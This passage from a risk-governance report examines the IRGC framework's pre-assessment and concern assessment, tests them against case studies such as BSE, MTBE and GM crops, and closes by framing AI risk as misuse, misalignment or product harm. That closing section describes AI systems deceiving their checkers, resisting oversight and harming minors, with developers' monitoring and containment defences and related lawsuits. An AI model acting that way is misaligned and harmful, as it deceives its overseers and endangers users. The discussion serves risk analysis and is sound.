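The division is useful because one element can be high while another is low. The villagers beside the sprayed fields might be very anxious but have no organisation, so psychological stress would be high but pressure on the regulator would be low. A well-funded campaign group could exert strong pressure over a risk that makes few people anxious. If a child in the village fell ill and the case became famous, shoppers might avoid vegetables from the whole district, including those from farms that never spray. Neither British instrument directly scores losses from this kind of spill-over effect.

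Assessors can compare forecasts of conflict and spill-over with later events, such as complaints, court cases and lost sales. But Renn gives no levels for the four elements and no rule for combining them, and he offers such lists only as a guide. Two assessors could therefore use the same four headings and reach quite different judgements. The third element, "potential for social conflict and mobilisation", largely repeats the criterion it was meant to help break down.

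### Overlap, stand-ins and averages

The Treasury tool can show why a particular group is worried, even if the group is very small. The HSE model's score also depends on whether enough people feel at risk for the concern to extend across society, so it might give the crop spraying a low score however strongly forty villagers felt. The German criterion is the most useful of the three for anticipating the consequences of concern, such as protests or a loss of confidence in the regulator.

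All three instruments have overlapping factors, which matter most when assessors combine the scores. In the HSE model, distrust of scientific advice counts towards both the lack of an informed choice and the lack of trust in knowledge. The perceived size of the risk is one of the three main conditions and also feeds into the worrying characteristics. There may be good reasons to count these factors twice, but without calibration data nobody can tell how much extra weight they should have. The German elements also overlap, since unfairness can cause both stress and conflict, but this matters less as long as assessors report the elements separately.

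All three instruments can also produce scores without any evidence from the public. HM Treasury allows officials to rely on experts in public behaviour when a decision is urgent, or on an expert assessment when time is short and public views are already well known. It also suggests asking experts on the risk which concerns to explore first. This saves time, but if an expert expects a food scare to be about trust, interviewers may ask mostly about trust and hear little about dread. To address this, an agency could have its experts write down their predicted scores before the interviews, then compare them with the scores based on the interviews. After several comparisons, the agency would know how far to rely on its experts in an emergency.

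Averages across groups can be misleading even when every score comes from the people concerned. In the crop-spraying example, the average for control is 3 if the two groups have equal weight. Level 3 describes a risk that others impose but that people can mostly control themselves. This fits neither the farmers, who choose to spray, nor the villagers, who can do little about it. The average also depends on how many people from each group attend, even if nobody changes their mind. Across all six indicators, the farmers average 2 and the villagers 3.5. The overall average would be 2.75 at a meeting with equal numbers of each, but 3.2 at one with four villagers for every farmer.

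HM Treasury advises officials to record irreconcilable positions separately. When members of a group disagree, Mansfield suggests rerunning the HSE model with the different scores to see how much the disagreement affects the overall score. The groups' separate profiles would still be needed to show what they disagree about.

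## How much weight public concerns should carry

An agency may know that the villagers beside a sprayed field score 4 for dread but not know whether that is a reason to ban the spray. Renn thinks the most important policy question in the study of risk perception is how to treat such perceptions. He describes two opposite answers and rejects both.

### Correcting the public or bargaining with it

According to the first answer, only scientific concepts of risk hold for everybody, so risk managers should correct mistaken perceptions through education. If toxicologists found that the dose in the gardens was far below any harmful level, the agency would send the villagers a leaflet explaining this. If some villagers still objected, the agency would try to explain the finding more clearly.

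The opposite answer is that no universal standard exists for ranking one concept of risk above another. On this view, when a society needs a collective decision, everyone with a concept of risk negotiates over which to use, and scientists have no privileged position. The toxicologist's probability of illness would have the same standing in that negotiation as the villagers' sense that the farm is trespassing on their gardens.

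Education works when people object because they have misjudged how many illnesses the spray will cause, but not when they accept the estimate and still object to the spraying. Negotiation allows for the latter objection, but it also opens the estimate to bargaining. A powerful farmers' union might bargain the estimate down from ten illnesses to two, although the chemical would still make ten people ill.

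### The council's own position

Renn argues that everyone has the same right to raise a concern and bring it to the negotiating table, but that judging how far an activity meets or violates that concern is mainly a task for people with "the knowledge, skills and/or the experience" to measure causes and effects. The villagers can say that they care about their children's health and about having no choice, while toxicologists estimate how much spray reaches the gardens and what it does there.

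Renn's example is that people accept higher risks when they are in control. Economists who would rather treat all risks equally have no authority to rule this preference out. Suppose a budget could prevent either ten deaths among climbers or eight among people living beside a chemical plant. If only deaths counted, the money would go to protecting the climbers. In Renn's view, decision-makers may also consider that the plant's neighbours never chose their risk, and could reasonably protect them first. But the estimate of eight deaths would stay the same even if the neighbours believed the plant would kill eighty of them.

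Renn thinks it is wrong to give intuitive estimates the same standing as systematic observation, and equally wrong to dismiss people's other reasons for concern because experts find them irrational. He also wants managers to educate the people who raised the concerns by sharing the best available knowledge with them.

HM Treasury adopted almost the same position in its 2005 guidance, except that its wording has experts judge how far the public's concerns are "valid", whereas Renn has them judge how far the activity affects what people are concerned about. Renn's version is more defensible because experts have no special knowledge of what people are right to mind. An expert on pesticide spray, for example, can say how much drifts off a field, but not whether the neighbours should object to it.

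### From findings to a verdict

The results of concern assessment are first used in risk characterisation, where they appear in the same profile as the risk estimates. Scientists point out where public perception differs from the technical estimate. They also consider fairness and public acceptance when they judge how serious the risk is.

The considerations in risk evaluation include the scope for compensation and the potential for social mobilisation. If 60 percent of the villagers call the spraying unacceptable, that figure is evidence about the village and belongs in the risk profile. Whether it should count against the spraying is a value judgement that a survey cannot settle.

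Renn gives no weights for any of this. He mentions that some Swiss cantons tried round tables where industry, officials, environmentalists and neighbourhood groups sought consensus on where to draw the lines between acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risks.

Another approach is to set risk limits in advance. A British framework, which HM Treasury reproduces in a table, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers and 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the general public. Below about 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both. The table does not explain the tenfold difference, but a plausible reason is that workers have some choice about their jobs and receive wages, while the public bears the risk without either. If so, the limits already give some weight to concern about imposed risks, without anyone having to measure that concern in each case.

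### The price of a feared death

HM Treasury's guidance also shows how fear can change the amount a government is willing to spend. It starts from a value of £1 million to £1.5 million, in 2002 prices, for preventing one accidental death. Economists derive such values by asking people what they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, for example from 8 in 100,000 a year to 4 in 100,000. If people would pay, say, £50 each on average, 25,000 of them would together pay £1.25 million, and the measure would prevent one death among them.

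In HM Treasury's example, a safety measure is expected to prevent 25 deaths in traffic accidents. If preventing each death is valued at £1 million to £1.5 million, the measure is worth £25 million to £38 million (the guidance rounds up from £37.5 million). A cost within this range would be acceptable.

Suppose the 25 deaths would be from cancer. HM Treasury cites emerging evidence that people will pay more to avoid particularly feared deaths, and HSE, the workplace safety regulator, was doubling the value at the time.

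| | Accidental deaths | Specially feared deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing one death | £1–1.5 million | £2–3 million |
| Preventing 25 deaths | £25–37.5 million | £50–75 million |

The multiple fits Renn's division of labour well. The public's preferences affect the value placed on each death, and the assessors estimate the number of deaths. If people wrongly believed that the measure would prevent 250 cancers, the table would stay the same.

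HSE had commissioned research on the right multiple, and HM Treasury expected the results in autumn 2005. Until then, officials were to work out the switching value, the multiple at which their decision would change, and ask whether that multiple was reasonable. A £60 million measure would need a multiple of at least 2.4 with the lower value per death, or 1.6 with the higher one. HSE's multiple of 2 lies in between, so the decision would depend on which value the officials used.

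Doubling the value can also mean that fewer lives are saved when money is short. If road schemes can prevent deaths for £1 million each, £50 million spent preventing 25 deaths from cancer could instead prevent 50 accidental deaths. Anyone who applies the doubled value has to consider that a fair exchange. It may be fair, since part of the extra value probably reflects the long illness before a death from cancer, which is a harm in itself as well as something people fear.

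For other concerns, HM Treasury is more cautious. Officials should first look for a cheaper remedy, such as better communication or more involvement in the decision. If only very expensive action would reassure people, officials can ask them whether it is worth the money and show them what else the money could buy. Continued concern may justify the spending if the public appears to accept the cost. Officials should then review the decision from time to time, because opinion can change.

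Showing people the alternatives is a good test of how much a concern matters to them, but the result depends on whom officials ask. Forty villagers might approve a £5 million scheme to protect their gardens if taxpayers elsewhere paid for nearly all of it.

### Fears that rest on error

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is more sceptical of public fears. In *Misfearing* (2006), he argues that people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. He attributes both mistakes to bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to process information, and thinks the mistakes cause serious problems for governments.

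The case for discounting such fears is strongest when people would reject the resulting policy by their own standards. Suppose shoppers want a ban on a preservative because they believe it kills 100 people a year, when it kills only one. If the money spent on the ban could instead prevent 80 road deaths, a government that imposed the ban would be failing the shoppers, because their aim was to save lives.

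Sunstein was answering *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006), a review of his book *Laws of Fear*. The reviewers explained people's fears by cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit one's view of how society should be. For example, someone who distrusts large companies may find it easier to believe that a chemical plant is dangerous than a neighbour who admires industry does. In an earlier blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Kahan (2005) had called Sunstein's account the "irrational weigher" model because it treats people as weighing costs and benefits badly.

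Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, and that cultural differences arise partly through social influence. On this view, a shopper who thinks the preservative is deadly because all her friends do is still mistaken. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that cultural worldviews pervade expert assessments as well as popular ones. They argued that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular perceptions as the product of bounded rationality.

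Sunstein is right that expressing someone's worldview does not make a false belief about deaths true or a good basis for spending. But the psychometric studies of nuclear power suggest that people may still object after the belief is corrected.

Renn's rule handles both points as long as people state their values openly, but they often have a reason not to. Many regulators can act only against harm to health or the environment. A resident who dislikes industrial farming therefore has to talk about cancer to get a hearing, and an official who refutes the cancer claim may think he has answered her objection. He could check by asking what she would want if the reassuring figures were right. Renn mentions that countries disagree about whether to make people wear bicycle helmets, even though the statistics are straightforward.

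Kahan and colleagues also offer what they consider the best defence of Sunstein's programme. When regulators rely on expert cost-benefit analysis, they avoid openly endorsing one group's vision of society over another's, which keeps a divisive and illiberal kind of politics out of the law. An argument about pounds per death is usually calmer than one about whether industrial farming is a decent way to live. But the people who lose may never hear their actual objection discussed. Kahan and his co-authors leave open the difficult task of devising procedures that are rational, respond to the public and respect different worldviews.

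### Facts from the public

Some critics, including the sociologists of science Brian Wynne and Ulrike Felt and the science policy scholar Andy Stirling, object to separating "risk" from "concern" at all. In their view, the division makes experts the source of facts and the public the source of feelings, though lay people also dispute the facts and what the assessment should be about.

Wynne's best-known case concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. In June 1986, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor reached the hills, the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last three weeks because they assumed the soil would bind the radioactive caesium, as clay soils do. But plants in the acid, peaty soil of the hills kept absorbing the caesium, sheep kept eating the plants, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

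The farmers also criticised the scientists' field trials. To test a soil treatment, the scientists had fenced sheep into small plots, and the farmers told them that hill sheep do badly when they cannot roam. The scientists later abandoned the trials for much the same reason. A survey of the farmers' worries might have found their anger and distrust, but it could easily have missed that they knew something about sheep that the scientists needed for the trials.

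Reviewers in the 2008 book edited by Renn and Walker raised further issues. Eugene Rosa, an American sociologist whom Renn had thanked for help in balancing realist and relativist views of risk, discussed the definition of risk, the estimation of uncertainty, and the framework's political implications and unintended consequences. He judged the framework favourably overall and expected it to provide "effective guidance for risk policymakers and managers". Ragnar Löfstedt and Marjolein van Asselt acknowledged its strengths but wanted it simplified further, positioned more clearly and partly rethought.

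A manager who receives a long list of considerations without weights can justify almost any verdict. Renn and Walker returned to this problem at the end of the book, in a section calling for simpler risk evaluation. But simplicity may conflict with what Wynne wants, because the simplest arrangement is to have one team report the facts and another report the feelings.

Van Asselt and Renn (2011) later condensed the approach in *Risk governance*, replacing a sequence of steps with three principles: communication and inclusion, integration, and reflection. They meant these as a summary of what people should seriously consider when organising risk governance. The principles do not determine how much a particular concern should count.

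### How far the functional distinction helps

Renn's defence is his functional distinction between evidence and values. This distinction separates two kinds of claim, but it does not by itself mean that one kind belongs to experts and the other to the public.

His wording partly supports this reading. He gives the main say on causes and effects to people with knowledge, skills "and/or" experience, which could include a hill farmer. He also allows outsiders to take part in appraisal if their knowledge would improve it. In principle, the Cumbrian farmers could therefore have contributed to the risk assessment itself. The charge that the framework reduces the public to a source of feelings goes too far.

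The critics have a stronger case about how the work is organised. The IRGC's 2017 revision still keeps physical harm and public concern as separate parts of appraisal, so a factual claim can be put in the wrong part. Suppose a villager tells an interviewer that the spray drifts furthest on still evenings, which is when the farm usually sprays. The interviewer may record this as a worry about control, although it is a testable claim about physics. Renn provides no explicit step for sending it back to the scientists who modelled the drift.

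An agency could fix this by listing the factual claims from the interviews and having the risk assessors answer each one in writing. Someone outside the team should check the answers, because otherwise the assessors would be judging challenges to their own estimate.

Disputes about framing are harder to handle in this way. Renn deals with them in pre-assessment, but people may not realise what an assessment leaves out until they see the results. The US National Research Council proposed a different arrangement in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently*, the council wanted risk characterisation to depend more on the decision at hand than on the available science, and to cover risks that matter to the affected parties, including threats to their economic well-being and their social, cultural and ethical values.

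Under that arrangement, the villagers' sense of trespass would be one of the harms to assess. This answers Wynne's objection better than a separate study of concerns, but it makes the assessment larger and gives it no obvious boundary. Any boundary may also shift. Wong (2015), in *The Mutable Nature of Risk and Acceptability*, argues that risk problems are fluid and that their stakeholders change with them, which makes it hard to establish what is acceptable. If a new housing estate brought families with asthmatic children to the village, last year's profile of concerns would be out of date.

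The functional distinction also does little to address the experts' values. If Kahan and Slovic are right that worldviews affect expert assessments, a concern assessment that studies only the public misses an influence on the result. Publishing the scientific conventions in advance would reveal some of that influence. The agency could also give its assessors the same questionnaire as the villagers and publish both sets of answers.

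The distinction still holds, but experts can claim less authority from it. They should have the main say on a factual question when their knowledge covers the case, but the experts in Cumbria lacked the relevant knowledge of the soil.

### Whether protest should count

Renn includes the potential for social mobilisation among the considerations for risk evaluation. This could favour whoever protests the loudest.

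Suppose two villages of 1,000 people each border sprayed fields. In the first, 600 people are very worried, but many of them rent their homes from the farm and only five complain. In the second, 100 people are very worried and 80 of them join a campaign with a lawyer. A representative survey would find more concern in the first village, while an assessment of mobilisation potential would rank the second higher. An agency that acted on the second result would give less protection to the people who had the most to lose by complaining.

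The people who face the most danger are often also poor. According to Eco-Business' *When it comes to risk, everyone needs to be heard*, Americans below the federal poverty line, then $23,550 a year for a family of four, are much more likely than others to face high risks from air pollution. The article, by a risk perception researcher, also reports that African-American communities do not share a single view of risk, contrary to a common assumption. An agency therefore cannot learn what such a community thinks from one or two prominent spokespeople.

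Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. HM Treasury accepts stricter controls than usual where a risk might seriously threaten consumer confidence. Shoppers can stop buying vegetables, which gives the industry and the government a reason to reassure them, but the people who live beside the field have no comparable way to apply commercial pressure.

Agencies also have good reasons to take protest seriously. A survey may record mild dislike and desperate fear as the same answer, whereas giving up every weekend to a campaign is good evidence of strong feeling. Conflict also causes problems such as delays, court cases and lost trust, and an agency that ignored them would plan badly.

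Renn's framework partly protects quieter groups by treating unfairness as a separate element, which assessors look for whether or not anyone has complained. HM Treasury also tells officials to reach a representative cross-section of the public. But if groups learn that an agency considers the likelihood of protest when judging whether a risk is tolerable, they have a reason to threaten more protest than they intend.

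The likelihood of protest is a forecast, so it would fit better in risk characterisation with the other forecasts. The agency could then list the expected cost of conflict separately and weigh it against the other costs and benefits. If that cost changed the decision on spraying, the agency should say so when it announces the decision.

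## The record of the two steps in use

The argument for pre-assessment and concern assessment is that they lead to better decisions. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from case studies, mostly by the IRGC or people who worked with it. These studies explain fairly well how decisions went wrong, but offer much less evidence that either step would have prevented the mistakes.

### Warnings that people had and questions they did not ask

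The IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) lists 23 common failures, ten in assessing risks and thirteen in managing them, and illustrates each with real cases. Three relate directly to the two steps: missing or exaggerating early warnings, knowing too little about how people perceive a risk, and leaving out people who should have been involved.

In several of the cases about warnings, the authorities had the information but did too little with it. British scientists first diagnosed bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) in cattle in 1986. In May 1988 a meeting at a national standards institute concluded that it might be transmissible to humans. In May 1990 a domestic cat was found to have a similar disease, and that August researchers infected a pig by injecting diseased material into its brain. Yet in 1990 the government still claimed "clear scientific evidence that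 British beef is perfectly safe".

By September 2009, 165 people had died of the human form of the disease. The IRGC attributes the weak response to an "unwillingness to know", the harm the truth would do to the beef industry, and institutional failures. It lists the case under responding to warnings, which is part of management. A better system for detecting signals would probably have changed little, because officials already had several signals and a reason to play them down.

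The petrol additive MTBE is a better argument for pre-assessment. American refiners had used it since the late 1970s, and used more from 1992 to meet clean-air rules because it reduces carbon monoxide in exhaust. Laboratory work from 1990 had suggested that it breaks down slowly and moves easily through groundwater, but nobody assessed what would happen if it leaked from underground tanks across the country. In the mid-1990s it was found in the drinking water of several communities, including Santa Monica, California. Its taste and smell made large amounts of water undrinkable, although researchers never established its health effects with certainty.

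In the framework's terms, the selection rule covered effects on air but not on water. The relevant knowledge existed before refiners increased their use of MTBE, so this criticism depends less on hindsight than the IRGC's account of the subprime crisis does. Still, a pre-assessment would have helped only if it had included someone with a reason to ask about water. Some environmental groups and regulators supported MTBE because they wanted cleaner air, so consulting them alone might have reinforced the narrow focus on air. A water company would have been more likely to ask about the tanks.

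### The Nagara River barrage

The IRGC's main example of excluded stakeholders is a barrage, a dam-like barrier, at the mouth of the Nagara River in Japan. The authorities planned it in 1968 to control floods and protect the water supply. Members of the public wanted the risk assessment to also cover nature conservation and sustainability, but the Ministry of Construction and the Water Resources Development Agency had defined the project traditionally, as a matter for public engineers. Both bodies at first refused to listen to these objections and dismissed complaints about the lack of participation. Lawsuits and other conflicts delayed construction.

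Eventually the authorities brought local people's knowledge into the assessment, and a proposal emerged for public monitoring of the barrage's effects on the river. Planning for construction could then proceed. The IRGC concludes that the conflict "might have been less protracted" if the authorities had involved local people earlier.

A year later, IRGC's shorter policy brief, also titled *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010), cited the same project as evidence that "thoughtful and early involvement" of citizens can make large projects more acceptable. Both documents refer to a 2008 study by Okada and colleagues. But according to the 2009 document, citizens were involved late, so the project is not an example of early involvement working. It may show that late involvement is better than none, and it suggests that early involvement is sensible.

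The IRGC reports that planning moved forward, but that is only one measure of success. It does not show that the opponents came to accept the barrage, since some may simply have lost, or that the river fared better.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the 2009 study, the case on genetically modified (GM) crops comes closest to a retrospective test of both steps. Joyce Tait, who wrote the case, discusses the regulators' early choices separately from the companies' neglect of public values, but she does not organise the case by the framework's steps.

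The early choices about GM crops belong to pre-assessment. In the 1980s there was little firm evidence that the crops were either dangerous or safe, and governments had to decide which procedure to apply to them. The European Union set up a new system to examine each crop individually because of the process used to make it. The United States treated the crops as products and applied its existing rules for pesticides, food and animal feed. This choice of procedure was screening in Renn's sense, and it had lasting effects. The companies accepted the European system at first because they thought it would reassure the public and become less strict as evidence of safety accumulated. Instead it became stricter, as public opposition led to an unofficial moratorium from 1998 to 2004 and new rules in 2003 required still more precaution.

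In 2005, 58 percent of Europeans opposed GM foods. A concern assessment would have studied the sources of European unease, of which the IRGC lists several: a feeling that the technology interferes with nature, distrust of multinational companies and governments, doubts about who benefits, and fear of unexpected effects. Further safety tests could at least partly address the fear of unexpected effects, but would do little about the other concerns.

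According to Tait, the companies paid too little attention to consumers' values. They consulted some campaign groups but not the wider public, and expected any opposition to be brief. They then bought seed companies and proposed technologies that would stop GM plants from producing viable seed. These technologies would limit the spread of modified genes, but critics saw them as a way to stop farmers saving seed for the next year.

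However, the companies knew that the crops might alarm people, and in the late 1980s they learned that emphasising lower pesticide use could help their case. But many also sold insecticides and fungicides, and the new crops would undermine those sales. The companies could have learned more about what people feared from a survey, but they would still have had this conflict of interest.

Tait thinks earlier and better public engagement might have reduced the influence of the most strident opponents. She still considers an amicable settlement unlikely, because many opponents had ideological motives that evidence would not change. Industry and risk regulators see the European rules as a failure of evidence-based policy, while others see them as a victory for small campaign groups over powerful companies. Anyone testing whether concern assessment improves such a decision would therefore first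 have to define improvement.

### Why the herring recovered

The North Sea herring fishery is the IRGC's most favourable example. In 2017, the IRGC attributed the recovery by 2003 to both stock science and an assessment of fishermen's and the industry's concerns.

The 2009 study explains the same recovery differently. It credits quick and drastic action, including a 1997 agreement between the European Union and Norway, and support from the fishing industry. Citing a 2007 fisheries paper by Simmonds, the IRGC attributes this support partly to people's memory of the earlier collapse. It says a perhaps more important reason was that the fishery had few vessels and companies, and they had enough capital to benefit from long-term planning. Neither account mentions a survey, interviews or any other formal study of what fishermen thought.

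Both explanations could be true. Managers may have learned about the industry's worries in meetings and designed the quotas accordingly. But if a few well-funded companies already wanted to protect the stock, they might have supported the quotas without anyone assessing their concerns.

The fishery's history offers a rough comparison. During the 1960s managers saw the spawning stock fall rapidly and catches that were 80 percent juveniles, but they did not act in time, and the stock collapsed in 1975–76. In 1995 they again had warnings, and they acted. Since managers had warnings in both periods, detection alone cannot explain the difference. Memory of the collapse fits the timing well, but so would any other change between the two periods, such as better stock assessments.

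Other fisheries in the study partly support the explanation based on the number of companies. At least eleven coastal states fish for bluefin tuna in the Mediterranean, and regional bodies have been unable to enforce their quotas. The comparison is loose, since the tuna fishery differs from the herring fishery in many other ways, but it suggests that a sacrifice is easier to agree on when few parties have to make it.

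The 2009 study also gives conflicting dates. In one passage, the herring fishery closes in 1978 and reopens in 1981, while the stock takes 19 years to recover from the collapse. In another, the fishery itself reopens after 19 years. This discrepancy does not settle which of the two explanations is right, but it is a reason not to rely much on the example. The example shows at most that scientific warnings and industry support can work together, and it is not good evidence for concern assessment as a separate step.

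### Tests and influence

According to *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, a later book chapter on the framework, researchers also tested its "efficacy and practicability" in short case studies on subjects such as stem cells, nature-based tourism and Europe's gas infrastructure. They asked whether the framework helped to cover all relevant issues and develop suitable strategies, and the results led to several revisions.

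These are useful tests of whether people can apply the framework and whether it has obvious gaps. They cannot show that it leads to better results, because a longer list of issues may not change what anyone decides. According to the chapter, analysts often forget the concern assessment. If so, some organisations that claim to use the framework may have skipped one of its most distinctive parts.

In their 2025 history of the council, Morgan and colleagues conclude that it influenced both research and policy, but concede that this influence has been hard to measure beyond anecdotes. Granger Morgan chaired the council's scientific and technical body, and his coauthors include Marie-Valentine Florin, who was the council's managing director, and Renn, who led the work on the framework. They are well placed to know what the council did, but they also have a personal interest in how people judge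 it.

They report that professional guidelines cite the framework and that researchers in China have used it to study food safety, natural disasters and campus bullying. In policy, they think the council mainly influenced advisers at bodies such as the OECD and the European Union, who adapted its advice to their own needs. Their most specific example is Liu Yanhua, a Chinese vice-minister and member of the council's board, who later applied its approach to climate risks as chair of China's expert committee on climate change. This is evidence of influence, but the paper does not identify a decision that changed as a result.

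The paper also describes six areas of the council's work, including small nuclear reactors, synthetic biology and self-driving cars. These accounts report workshops, expert judgements and recommendations, but none describes a concern assessment that changed a decision.

Morgan and colleagues argue that the COVID-19 pandemic demonstrated the relevance of the council's guidance on systemic risk, and that governments and other organisations drew on ideas about resilience. However, the article they cite for this is the IRGC's own. Resilience is also mainly a management strategy, so its use during the pandemic would provide little evidence about the two earlier steps. More relevant evidence would be, for example, that governments which had studied parents' concerns before closing schools made different choices from those which had not.

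The paper acknowledges in a note that the council had difficulty becoming involved in risks that cross borders and sectors, the kind for which it had mainly designed its framework. According to the note, the council also had difficulty being invited to advise national governments, which make many of the rules.

The council's closure for lack of funding is weaker evidence of the framework's quality, because a method can keep or lose funding regardless of how sound it is. The authors add that the risk centres at both of Switzerland's federal technical universities have also closed.

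### What a fair comparison would need

The 2009 study was not designed to measure how often skipping a step leads to failure. The IRGC chose illustrations that had some consensus or for which it could describe a range of opinions, and it acknowledges that such analyses are always partly subjective. Most of the cases are failures, so they cannot show how often decisions turned out well when the same steps were skipped.

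Failed decisions must be compared with successful ones to see whether a concern assessment made a difference. For example, if 15 of 20 failed decisions had no concern assessment, and 60 of 80 successful ones also had none, the failure rate would be 20 percent both with the assessment (5 of 25) and without it (15 of 75).

Even a real difference between the groups might not be due to concern assessment. An agency that pays for surveys and focus groups may also have better scientists, more time and a less hostile public. Agencies may commission concern assessments mainly when they expect trouble, which would make the step look worse than it is.

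The study includes one example of more informative evidence, from a different policy whose results researchers could measure against its aim. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration set out to reduce workplace injuries through inspections and fines. Evaluations covering 1972 to 1975 found no evidence that this had lowered the reported injury rate. The agency then concentrated on workplaces with a history of serious violations, and an economist later estimated that enforcement reduced injuries by 5 to 10 percent between 1975 and 1983.

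Concern assessment could be tested in a similar way. An agency with twenty comparable decisions to make, such as where to put mobile phone masts, could carry out a concern assessment for ten chosen at random. It would choose the measures of success in advance, such as delays, court cases and whether residents thought the process fair, and have outsiders compare the results. To test pre-assessment, researchers could give two groups of analysts the information that was available about an additive such as MTBE before it came into wider use, with the name removed. Only one group would work through the IRGC's questions, and the researchers would count how many analysts in each group asked about groundwater.

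Morgan and colleagues cite no independent study of this kind, and they refer readers to the council's own annual reports for details of its impact. The closest to an outside evaluation that they mention is the Swiss government's review before the council's 2012 move to Lausanne. By their account, the review considered the value of the council as a whole, not whether pre-assessment or concern assessment had improved decisions.

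## AI risk as misuse, misalignment or product harm

Most of the IRGC's case studies cover past decisions, but the dispute over AI risk is still going on, and the people in it disagree about what kind of problem they face. Some worry mainly about misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do damage. Others worry about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Still others see product harm, in which a company offers a defective or poorly safeguarded product, and think ordinary safety, consumer and liability law should deal with it.

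Renn's questions about framing suit this dispute well, although their application here is original to this report. The table simplifies each framing.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Product harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An ability that criminals or hostile states could exploit | A capable system with unintended aims | A defective or poorly safeguarded product |
| Responsible party | The user, then the developer who gave access | The developer who trained the system | The company that designed, tested or sold it |
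| Evidence | Tests of dangerous abilities, records of attacks | Behaviour in tests, the system's written reasoning, theory | Injuries, complaints, internal company documents |
| Remedies | Limits on access, monitoring of users, stronger defences | Better training and oversight, containment | Damages, fines, court orders |

Many people accept more than one of these framings. They tend to part company over which deserves most of the money and attention.

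### Misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It treats misuse as a distinct problem, grouping risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because the remedies differ. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure.

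The developer first tests whether the model can do anything seriously dangerous. If it can, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use, restricts the riskiest abilities to vetted users and guards the model against theft. Testers then try to defeat these measures. Shah and colleagues point out that a failed attempt by the developer's own testers is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since a real attacker may try much harder. They would therefore give the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

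The misuse framing is attractive mainly because it assumes very little. Criminals and hostile governments exist, and we can foresee what they might do with a capable machine without first settling whether machines have aims of their own. Progress on alignment would not remove the danger and might add to it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. They think alignment could in principle avoid this side effect, but they consider good governance essential either way.

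Framing AI risk as misuse leaves out harm that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues define misuse as going against the developer's wishes, so their version also leaves out harm that the developer intends. Under their definition, a government that built a model to track its critics and used it for that purpose would not be misusing it.

### Misalignment

In misalignment, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the AI system itself is the adversary. It knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that satisfy its human checkers. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include even an instinctive bias that a model picked up in training.

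They propose two lines of defence. Developers should train the system to have the right aims, which requires them to judge its work well even when it is more capable than they are. In case the training fails, they should treat the system like an employee who might be a spy, by limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

The best argument for this framing is that developers have to work on remedies before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would make those remedies necessary. Shah and colleagues consider only harms that would be significant for humanity as a whole, and they argue that nobody can wait to see such a harm before preparing for it. In 2025 they considered it plausible that powerful systems would arrive by 2030. Supervision also gets harder as a system's abilities outgrow those of its supervisors.

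The argument is sound for irreversible harm, but it also means that an absence of disasters is weak evidence of safety, which makes the size of the danger hard to establish. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and estimates rely heavily on theory and expert judgement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates by two computer scientists, 99 percent from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, are among those who warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation.

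The misalignment framing leaves out harm from a system that does what its developer wanted. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and it keeps a depressed teenager talking until three in the morning. The chatbot may be aligned with the company's aims. Focusing on machines' aims can also draw attention away from the people who decided to build, test and release them.

### Product harm

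Consumer-protection officials ask more familiar questions, such as whether a company sold something unsafe or misled people about it. In 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), this was the first state action against an AI chatbot, and Kentucky blamed the service's human-like design and weak safeguards for harm to minors. In June Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, on grounds including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance.

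By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

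The best-known private case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

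The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. People harmed by a product have to show that it was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to prove negligence. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

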